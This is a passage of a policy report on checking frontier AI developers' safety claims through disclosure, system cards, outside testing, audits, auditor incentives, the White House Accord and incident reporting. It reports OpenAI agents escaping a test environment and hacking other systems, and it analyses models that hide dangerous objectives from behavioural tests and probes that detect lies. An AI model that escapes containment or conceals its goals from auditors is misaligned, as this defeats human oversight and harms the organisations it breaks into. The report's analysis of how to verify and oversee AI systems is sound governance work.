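A standard that names a particular test has the opposite problem. It gives a clear result at first, but then models improve until they all pass. Suppose two models answer 194 and 196 of 200 questions correctly. The difference is one percentage point, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the test no longer shows which model is better.

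This matters more for dangerous capabilities than for ordinary benchmarks. A low score on an exam about viruses is good evidence that a model cannot help much with a biological weapon, but a high score does not show that it can, because practical work is harder than an exam. Once every model scores highly, developers can no longer use the exam to rule out the danger and have to rely on expensive trials with people or on their own judgement, as Anthropic partly did with Fable 5.

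A test chosen when the Commission made its request in 2023 would have predated about twelve releases by the time the standard was listed. Committees can avoid this by leaving out specific tests, but then they are again writing standards for paperwork. NIST says its draft on testing will not focus on particular methods.

A better standard would set the lasting requirements, such as a comparison group, a limit fixed in advance and a rule for uncertain results, and leave a testing institute to choose the questions and keep them secret. The standard could also set a threshold for replacing the questions, for example when any model scores above 90%, and require developers to run the old and new versions side by side for one release so that the results stay comparable. The institute could then update the test every few months without a committee vote.

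## Getting disclosure that outsiders can use

A reporting template helps only if developers fill it in on time, leave out nothing important and give it to someone who can use it. Readers also need different information from it. A hospital choosing a model needs to know where the model fails, while a regulator may need biological test details that nobody should publish.

### What to ask for, and when

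| What to disclose | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods and all results, including unfavourable ones | On the day of release | The public, except for details that would help an attacker |
| What the safeguards should stop, and how often they fail | On the day of release | Failure rates to the public, technical workings to the regulator |
| Who outside the company tested the model, and for how long | On the day of release | The public |
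| Internal use of an unreleased model | Before staff begin to use it widely | The regulator, with a public summary later |
| Changes to the model, its tools or its safeguards | When the change takes effect | The public, in a dated log |

Developers often don't disclose how long outsiders had to test a model. The blogger miclchen tried to collect these periods in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, but for many models nobody had disclosed one. Even a stated period can mislead, because a tester who gets access seven days before a launch may not have seven days to work.

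A document that appears at launch comes too late for risks that arise inside the company, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. California's summaries of the risks from internal use can also come too late, because they are normally due only every three months. If a company starts using a new model the day after it sends a summary, officials may first read about the model three months later, when it could already be on sale. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI assess these risks before broad internal use. Sending the regulator a short notice at that point would take little extra work, since the company would already have assessed the risks.

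The developer should state in the change log which tests it repeated. Anthropic told readers within days what it had corrected in the Fable 5 system card, which is much better than silently replacing the file.

### Public or confidential

Many more people can read a public disclosure than work for any regulator, and some of them look for mistakes. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, found a possible mistake in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI's framework said that this rating should trigger safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

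OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also operate independently for long periods, and it believed this one could not. Readers can debate who was right only because OpenAI published both documents.

According to Inside Global Tech (2025), the experts whom California's governor commissioned also recommended "public-facing transparency requirements" as the best way to advance accountability.

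Confidential disclosure has two main justifications. A full account of a biological test or of a safeguard's weak points could help an attacker, and details of training methods could help a competitor. Anthropic gave the second reason when it redacted much of METR's evidence about the pace of its research. Both concerns can be genuine, but a company could also use them to hide something embarrassing.

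When disclosure is confidential, the public cannot tell whether officials read the material or acted on it. A reasonable compromise is to publish a redacted document and give the regulator the full one. SB 53 goes part of the way. It lets companies redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can later check whether the company redacted honestly.

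### How companies score

Three groups of researchers have scored companies largely on what they publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that companies had kept a set of promises from 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much companies reveal about how they build, release and monitor their main models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade companies' safety practices more broadly.

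| Subject | Companies | Criteria | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 16 | 30, yes or no | 53% | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| Transparency | 13 | 100, yes or no | 41 out of 100 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |
| Safety practices | 9 | 37, graded by experts | 1.3 out of 4.3 | Anthropic, 2.7 (C+) | Mistral, 0.3 (F) |

For the White House study, two researchers independently judged every company on every criterion, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the judgments, and the vague wording of the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

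A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. The company may still have kept its promise, since only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. This matters most for the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that cannot be right. No company met more than two of the three criteria, so the five with any points could not have raised the average above 21%.)

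Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about security could make theft easier. But at least one company met each of the three criteria, which suggests the others could say more without much danger.

High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those whose models produce neither got full credit. All 16 reported what their models can do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of risk that the commitment named. OpenAI came first overall even though it missed the criterion for reporting limitations. These results roughly fit the idea that companies mostly publish what helps them sell. A regulator can make selective reporting harder by fixing the list of tests in advance and requiring developers to report every result, including those from tests they abandoned.

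The transparency index also relies on two independent scorers, who agreed on 89% of their judgments. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but that overstates the decline in disclosure. Only nine of the 100 criteria stayed the same, several became stricter, and the set of companies changed. In 2024 every company had submitted a report, which gave it a chance to reveal something new. Still, some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 but not in 2025 how much computation and energy it used for training.

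The frontier developers reveal very little about how they build their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met at most three of the 34 criteria on training data, computing power and other inputs. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its tests, so outsiders cannot rule out that the training data included some of the answers.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, but IBM does not compete with the frontier developers and probably has less to lose by disclosing. The score also does not show that IBM's models are safe. The index groups only 15 of its 100 criteria under risks and mitigations, so a company could miss all 15 and still score 85.

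The safety index's reviewers graded the companies in six areas and decided for themselves how to weight each indicator. The Future of Life Institute cannot verify what the companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true. The grade for information sharing, on which Anthropic got a B+, also reflects a company's lobbying and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, so a company could publish everything and still lose marks for its politics.

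One ranking doesn't reliably predict another. OpenAI came first in the White House study and second in the safety index, but fifth in the transparency index among the six companies that researchers had followed since 2023. Someone choosing or regulating a model will learn more from the answers to particular questions than from the total score.

Scoring companies' disclosures seems to get them to reveal more. After Wan and colleagues sent companies their provisional results, the companies clarified or updated their disclosures, and their scores rose by almost ten points on average. Scoring is useful in this way if the criteria are good, but it also gives companies a reason to write for the scorers.

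### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and announced that it beat competitors on standard benchmarks, but published no model card (also called a system card). *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a six-page card followed three weeks later. The campaign group PauseAI dates the card to 16 April and notes that it did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added that outsiders had tested the model but did not name them. A longer report appeared in late June.

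PauseAI published an open letter about this, signed by sixty British lawmakers. Google replied that it had kept its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had been among the testers. Google had earlier explained that the release was "experimental", although it had already offered the model to all its free users.

Whether Google broke its promise is debatable. At the Seoul summit, it agreed to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, but the passage the lawmakers cited set no deadline. The lawmakers sensibly asked Google to commit to a fixed timetable and to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. Three weeks is a significant length of time because it is more than a quarter of the average interval between Anthropic's Fable releases.

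OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying the model was "not a frontier model". In both cases, the company argued that this type of product did not need a report yet, or did not need one at all.

OpenAI's practice with its "Pro" models in 2026 raises a similar question. In *The current SOTA [state-of-the-art] model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) point out that the system card for GPT-5.4 covered the "Thinking" version but not GPT-5.4 Pro, which was probably the best model in the world at several tasks. GPT-5.2 Pro had no card either. They noticed the problem only after they accidentally spent $6,000 testing GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the ordinary GPT-5.2 and got unexpectedly high scores on a biology benchmark.

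After readers objected, Mahajan and the co-author added that a Pro model is probably the ordinary model with extra machinery that lets it use more computation on each question. If so, testing the ordinary model may be enough, as long as the tests also account for what users could build around it. But OpenAI had tested the Pro version of GPT-5 separately for biological risk, because the ordinary version was close to a danger threshold and more computation could improve the results. Mahajan and the co-author think it very unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro poses a catastrophic risk. Even so, a developer should test and report on the strongest version it sells, since a malicious customer would buy that one.

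The next dispute was about what the system cards contain. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties, sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons (such as biological and chemical ones), harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI promised to place each new model in a tier for each category, but that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers.

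The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, does not cover loss of control. Whether or not OpenAI broke the law, readers of the Astra card could not find the ratings they would expect from the new framework.

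Developers' disclosures in 2026 therefore look better on timing than on content. California's law now requires a report with each new frontier model, and Anthropic and OpenAI published cards with their main releases. This judgment rests on individual cases, which do not show how common late or incomplete cards are. The gaps are probably larger for AI agents, which combine a model with tools and memory to carry out long tasks. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers disclosed any safety evaluations for only four of 13 highly autonomous agents. A card for the underlying model may miss dangers that come from the agent's tools.

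A complete card can still be hard to use. The six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was too short, but hardly any customers will read the 300 pages on Fable 5. Developers could put their main claims on two pages, in the same order each time, and link each claim to its evidence.

AI can also help outsiders read what companies disclose. Wan and colleagues used an agent built on Claude 4 to search the documents of six companies. On average, it found information that people had missed on 13 criteria per company and missed information that people had found on eight. It did worst when the answer required reading a few documents closely, and experts had to remove irrelevant findings. Newer models are probably better at this, so outsiders have less excuse for missing something because the documents are long, though a company can still put a bad result where people are unlikely to look.

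### Employees who know that a statement is false

Outsiders can spot a contradiction between two public documents, but usually only an employee would know that a published test result is false. An employee who says so may lose their job and, if their contract forbids criticizing the company, face a lawsuit.

California's ban on retaliation can protect an employee who reports a false public statement about catastrophic risk. However, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The special protections apply to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers altered test results, or an outside contractor who ran the tests, may have to rely on more general employment law.

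Company policies are no substitute. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but says the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism. The institute also urges Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to establish and publicise whistleblowing policies.

A better law would cover everyone who does work for a developer, including contractors and former employees, and let them report directly to the regulator. It would also override any contract that forbids this, and protect anyone who reasonably but mistakenly believed a statement was false. Without that protection, employees would have to prove their case before they could safely ask anyone to investigate it.

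### Whether disclosure raises public trust

According to the California report, public disclosure should increase trust in AI, but surveys provide little direct evidence of this. One of the largest is *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG. They questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found 46% willing to trust AI. In the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed before ChatGPT's release, trust had fallen.

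Leading developers began publishing system cards and safety frameworks during those years. This timing does not show that the documents reduced trust, because far more people were also using AI and hearing about its failures, and probably few of them had seen a system card. Most respondents said they would trust an AI system more if it came with assurances such as independent verification. But people's predictions about their own attitudes are weak evidence, and an independent check offers more assurance than a company's own account.

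The Gemini case suggests that disclosure can also damage trust when a company promises it and then delivers late. An honest report of a serious flaw may also lower trust, but deservedly. An experiment could test whether disclosure helps people decide whom to trust. Researchers would show one group an accurate summary of a careful developer's practices, another group the same for a careless developer, and a third group neither. If trust rose only for the careful developer, people would be using the information to judge developers, whereas if it rose equally for both, the summaries would be working as advertising.

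## Checking company claims by outside tests and audits

Even a complete system card, published on time, is the developer's own account, which outsiders can check in two ways. Testers examine one model, usually in the weeks before its release, to find out what it can do and whether its safeguards hold, but they seldom learn whether managers acted on the results. Auditors examine the company over a longer period, using its internal records, to find out whether it does what it says. Auditors who read only policies and records learn little about what a new model can do.

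### Access before release

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The UK institute has similar arrangements, as do private groups such as METR and Apollo Research. All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence when outsiders test, what they test and what they publish.

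On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary federal early-access programme. Companies can give the government a model 30 days before release so that officials can look for cybersecurity threats, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*. A draft had proposed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who says Trump was due to sign this version in late May but held back after industry objected.

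Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the order a step in the right direction but wanted the government to have the power "to block the release" of models that threaten national security (quoted in CGTN (2026)). Ten days after the order, the government used export controls, which Congress had written for other purposes, to stop Fable 5. Early access would be more useful if it led to a decision on release under a law written for that purpose.

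The criteria are also secret. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics fear this lets the government quietly favour some companies. The government has good reason to hide the test questions, because developers could otherwise train their models on them, but much less reason to hide which models qualify for review, what result would cause concern and what happens after such a result.

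Company claims are hard to check partly because nobody has agreed on the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework on this ground. There are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or even help with chemical and biological weapons, and the framework would have the American centre develop them later with the companies it evaluates. The centre probably has to work with the companies, because they know their models best, but it could keep the final say over the methods.

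An access agreement should give testers at least the following:

- the version that the developer intends to release, and prompt notice if it changes;
- a second version without safeguards, so that they can tell what the model is able to do from what the safeguards stop;
- the tools and reasoning time that a determined customer could buy;
- enough queries and computing power to repeat a test, since one attempt may fail by chance;
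- the right to report a serious danger to a regulator without the developer's permission.

After OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the only external investigation was a six-day visit to OpenAI's offices by three researchers in the summer of 2026. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that the researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the researchers' report.

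### How long testers get

Senator Mark Warner's 2026 bill, which opponents blocked, would have set the testing period at 45 days. The table compares the bill with the executive order and its draft.

| Testing period | Share of a 100-day release interval | Share of the 77-day average between Fable releases | Share of the 153 days from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days (executive order) | 30% | 39% | 20% |
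| 45 days (Warner bill) | 45% | 58% | 29% |
| 90 days (draft order) | 90% | 117% | 59% |

The last column understates how much time testing would take, because Anthropic released two new versions in those 153 days. Testing each for 45 days would have taken 90 of the 153 days, or 59%. Under a 90-day rule, testers would often still have been working on one version when the next arrived.

These shares may overstate the delay to a launch. A developer needs weeks for its own tests anyway, so if outsiders start at the same time with a nearly finished version, a 45-day period may delay the launch by only a week or two. However, the version they test may differ from the final one. The agreement could require them to repeat the most important tests on the final version, which should take days rather than weeks.

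A longer testing period also doesn't give each model more attention unless the institute hires more people. Suppose a new frontier model arrives every 14 days, roughly the pace in the spring and summer of 2026. The institute then has about two models under test at any time with a 30-day period (30/14), about three with 45 days, and more than six with 90 days. If it has 28 testers, each model gets an average of 28 × 14 = 392 tester-days in all three cases. The extra weeks help only with tests that are inherently slow, such as a trial in which volunteers plan a laboratory procedure.

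An institute could save time by giving minor updates a short check and keeping the full period for models that may have new dangerous abilities. It would need to run the short check itself, because a developer in a hurry has a reason to call an update minor.

### Limited release first

A developer can also release a model to a small group before selling it to everyone. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. About two months later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public.

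The main benefit was that it gave defenders a head start. A limited release is also much easier to reverse than a general one, since the developer has to cut off dozens of customers rather than millions. It can also reveal problems that appear only in real work.

Outsiders had trouble judging whether the restriction was necessary. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had made a real jump, to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic had far more evidence than Epoch, and it alone decided who got the model and when the limited release ended.

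The case also shows that a limited release can miss weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Vetted defenders have little reason to attack the safeguards, and Fable 5's were built for a different group of users. Amazon researchers got around them within three days of the general launch. A better limited release would include people the developer pays to break the safeguards, and an outside institute that reports whether they succeeded.

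Limited release can also be abused. The chosen organisations gain an advantage over competitors, and a developer can present an ordinary shortage of computing power as caution. A developer could publish the conditions for the next stage at the start, for example that users have fixed a certain share of the serious flaws they found, so that outsiders can check whether it waits for those conditions to be met.

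### Four levels of assurance

Pre-release tests can't reveal how a company behaves between launches. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company. Some months after those warnings, OpenAI's models started to break into other organisations' systems. An auditor with the right to read internal messages and interview staff might have seen the warnings, but someone who only tested the models would not have.

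Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

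An audit can be superficial or thorough, and readers need to know which it was. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Whether the company manages its risks, with more non-public information and less reliance on its word | The proposed near-term goal for leading developers |
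| AAL-3 | More than at AAL-2, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The status column shows that no auditor can yet rule out that a frontier developer is deceiving them. Anyone who relies on an audit today therefore still has to trust the company to some degree, but the auditor can use the levels to state how much trust is needed.

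Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. A finding about Fable 5's safeguards on 9 June, for example, would have expired by 1 July, when the model returned with a new filter. Auditors would therefore review slow-changing matters such as management periodically, monitor the product automatically, and carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

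Developers worry about leaks, so the paper borrows several protections from other fields. A company could show its most sensitive documents to a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI could also summarise material the company will not show outsiders. This would need care, because the auditor would have to trust a summary written by a model the company might control.

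Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI, and would gain from more demand for audits. Others work at universities and policy institutes and have less to gain. The comparison with accounting is a fair argument in the paper's favour, because companies have long shown sensitive records to financial auditors, but those auditors can rely on decades of agreed rules about what a correct account looks like.

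### How much access an auditor needs

Auditors tend to ask for as much access as possible, and companies resist. Goyal and colleagues measured how much difference access makes by varying how far into the model the auditor can see, how many queries the auditor can make, and how much computing power the auditor has. With the least access, the auditor sees only the model's answers. With more, the auditor sees the numerical scores behind those answers, and then the activity in the hidden layers, where the network does its intermediate calculations.

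The researchers used a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor. For each combination of resources, they trained the probe to do the audit using only those resources and recorded its best result. They then looked for combinations that gave equally good results, which show how far an auditor can make up for a lack of one resource with more of another.

| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
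|---|---|---|
| Estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and computing power |
| Detecting that the developer reported the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to hidden layers, especially early ones |
| Detecting lies in a model's replies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to a first hidden layer, with modest help from queries and computing power |

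An auditor needs many queries to compare how a model treats two groups. Suppose a model approves about half of all applicants, and an auditor submits 50 applications from each group. The standard error of the difference in approval rates is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/50), or 10 percentage points, so the auditor could easily miss a gap of 10 points. With 5,000 applications from each group, the standard error falls to one point. The auditor can gain this precision without seeing inside the model, by sending it more applications.

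If a dishonest developer replaces a model's answers with others, an auditor may collect thousands of plausible answers without noticing the switch. Access to the model's hidden layers helps because a false answer may not match the internal activity that should have produced it.

These results suggest that a company unwilling to open its model could compromise by offering more queries when the auditor wants to measure bias, but this would be a poor substitute for access when the auditor suspects manipulation. In the study, access to more layers sometimes failed to improve the probe's results on kinds of lies that were missing from its training, while more computing power continued to help.

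The exact numbers don't transfer to frontier models. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny (in the fairness task, each had only five input features), and even the language models were far from the frontier. The researchers also used known correct answers to train the probe, whereas a real auditor usually has no reliable set of known lies by the model under audit. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that another design might do better with the same resources.

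### Claims that tests of behaviour cannot settle

Some claims are hard to verify no matter how many queries the auditor makes. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour can show that it has an ability, or measure its bias, but cannot show that it has no hidden objective. A model that conceals such an objective during a test produces the same results as a model without one.

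One paper calls assurance "fragile" when an independent party cannot reproduce the check or when the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim, though the claim may still be true. It uses "audit gap" for the difference between the access that a law's claims seem to require and the access that independent verifiers have. By the paper's coding, California's SB 53 has one of the widest gaps, because it deals with catastrophic risks but gives outsiders little more than documents and the public product. This reading is somewhat strained, because SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish a policy and follow it, and does not require them to prove that a model has no hidden objective.

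The argument about hidden objectives depends on how well a model can conceal them. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden objective, and that a model without one always passes the test. If the test exposes 90% of models that have one, a pass reduces the chance from 5% to about 0.5%. If it exposes only 10%, a pass reduces the chance to about 4.5%. The test is useless only if it never exposes a hidden objective, but nobody knows the detection rate, especially for models that recognise tests. A regulator should therefore treat a pass as weak evidence that a model has no dangerous hidden objective.

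Looking inside a model can help auditors. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which several teams audited a model that had been given a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but a team that could only send queries did not. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

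Even that error rate is a problem when deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 replies are deceptive and the probe catches 97 of them, it also flags about 999 honest replies, so fewer than one in ten flagged replies are deceptive. An auditor could still use the probe to choose which replies to examine. Existing detectors also miss some kinds of lies altogether, especially when the conversation contains no sign of them.

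Seth and Sankarapu accept that methods for reading a model's internal activity are not yet good enough to close the gap. They want laws to limit reliance on behavioural tests, and want developers to extend their voluntary agreements so that outside testers can examine internal activity too. Testers could, for example, compare a model before and after a stage of training, or replace part of its internal activity to see how the output changes. Such testing would be a useful trial. For now, an auditor should decline to certify that a model has no hidden objectives, and report which methods failed to find any.

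### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with excellent access may still write a flattering report if the company can hire someone else next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on this, from a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Gujarat required certain plants to have an auditor measure their pollution every year, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers and the state regulator divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other they made four changes:

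- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants.

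Applying this to AI calls for caution. The researchers made all the changes at once, so the effect of each one cannot be separated. They could also check an auditor by taking a second reading from the same chimney. An AI auditor's finding on how often a filter fails can be checked in much the same way, but no instrument measures hidden objectives or the quality of a safety judgement. Gujarat's plants faced a numerical limit and a regulator that could shut them down, while most frontier developers face neither. Assigning auditors at random is also much harder with six AI companies than with hundreds of plants, when only a few auditors have the necessary skills and some already work for one of the six.

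The basic lesson probably still applies, because it concerns auditors' incentives rather than what they audit. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and an independent body could choose each company's auditor from a short list, after excluding those with a conflict of interest. The body could then have a second team repeat part of some audits.

Rechecking audits deters false findings only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the body rechecks one audit in five, and each recheck has a 50% chance of exposing a false finding. An auditor who reports a false finding to please a client then has a 10% chance of getting caught, so the penalty must be worth more than ten times what the auditor gains. A ban on auditing any frontier developer might be enough, though the loss of one contract would hardly be.

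Brundage and colleagues recommend a body with that power, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and staff to wait before moving between auditors and developers. A strict waiting period could worsen the shortage of experts, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

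### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The signed text is very short. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, which quotes much of it, each company should establish four layers of control:

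1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and how well they are aligned, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
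4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord gave no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should have its internal safety team and its outside auditor in place, and should say publicly how and when it will introduce technical controls.
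- By 31 January 2027, it should have adopted minimum standards for those controls. It will also try to have independent directors meet by then to check whether it is keeping to the accord.

The final deadline is 124 days after the signing, which is quick compared with any of the statutes. But the companies have not agreed on a deadline for the audits, so the board committee might meet before its auditor has found anything. The companies are also due to hire auditors a month before they have to set the minimum standards that those auditors will presumably check. An auditor could use that month well by telling a company that its draft standards are too vague to audit, but an auditor who helps write the standards should not later judge them.

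The phrase "operating as intended" limits the audit more than the dates do. Suppose a company intends its filter to stop 60% of dangerous requests, and it does. An auditor can truthfully report that the control works, even though 40% of the requests get through. An audit of the kind that Brundage and colleagues propose would also compare the company's intention with outside standards. The accord's third layer allows a company to choose such an audit, but a much weaker one would also meet the requirement.

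Critics in the audit business have focused on who will do the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships before an audit and to state what it left out. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both articles come from people who sell audits and would benefit from rules that keep out cheaper rivals, but the Gujarat trial suggests they are right about the danger.

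Desai also points out that checking company claims takes two kinds of expertise. People who test models may know little about checking a company's internal controls, and accountants may know little about models. One recent product combines an accountants' examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. At Anthropic's recent release pace, that is slightly less than one round of tests for each new Fable version.

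Supporters present the accord as evidence that the industry can govern itself. Trump called it "morally binding", and David Sacks, who has advised him on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said "safety is how trust is earned". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the aim was to give Americans and customers confidence that the technology works as intended (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei described the accord as only a start.

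The strongest argument for the accord is that six competitors accepted outside audits and board oversight at the same time, so none has to fear carrying the burden alone. It also gives directors a specific duty, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they weren't told about a problem. But the accord creates no legal requirements and names no penalty, and Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

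The published commitments also do not require a company to name its auditor or publish the findings. The accord could therefore raise public confidence before anyone outside the companies has evidence that their controls work. Each company could prevent this by publishing the auditor's name, fee and other business with the company, and the audit's scope, the access granted and the level of assurance reached. Publishing these details would not help an attacker or reveal a trade secret.

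The accord acknowledges that its measures may eventually become law. Illinois's annual audit requirement probably takes effect the day after the companies' deadline for hiring auditors. A developer covered by both has good reason to look for one auditor who can satisfy both, so the Illinois rules may determine how demanding the federal promise is.

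## Reporting incidents and sharing warnings

An incident report can reach officials within days of a failure, whereas an annual audit may come months later. Incident reports shorten the first stage of the governance lag, the time it takes to notice a problem, and can warn other developers before their own models fail in the same way. But developers can only report what they have noticed, and several times in 2026 they learned of incidents weeks or months after they happened.

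### What a reporting rule has to settle

The hardest choice is what counts as an incident. If a rule applies only after people have died, officials will learn little that they haven't already heard on the news. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that developers should report whatever is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks. That includes unexpected dangerous abilities and security failures, even if nobody was hurt.

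Developers are the obvious choice to report incidents because they hold the records, but a victim may notice an incident first. California and New York therefore also accept reports from the public, although officials only have to review those from developers.

Who receives a report affects how candid it is. A regulator can order a company to fix a problem, but the company may tell the regulator as little as possible for fear of a fine. Companies may disclose more to a body that can't punish them, but that body has to persuade others to act.

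With a short deadline, a warning arrives before anyone fully understands what happened, so it makes sense to ask for a brief notice first and a full account later. Arnold and Llerena suggest this for cases in which a detailed report would distract staff from stopping the incident. When officials publish a report, they can explain the lesson and, as with system cards, withhold details that would help an attacker.

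### The duties in California, New York and the EU

The table compares the duties in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU. The text of SB 53 comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the text of the RAISE Act comes from the New York State Senate. Illinois defines a reportable incident in the same way as California and New York.

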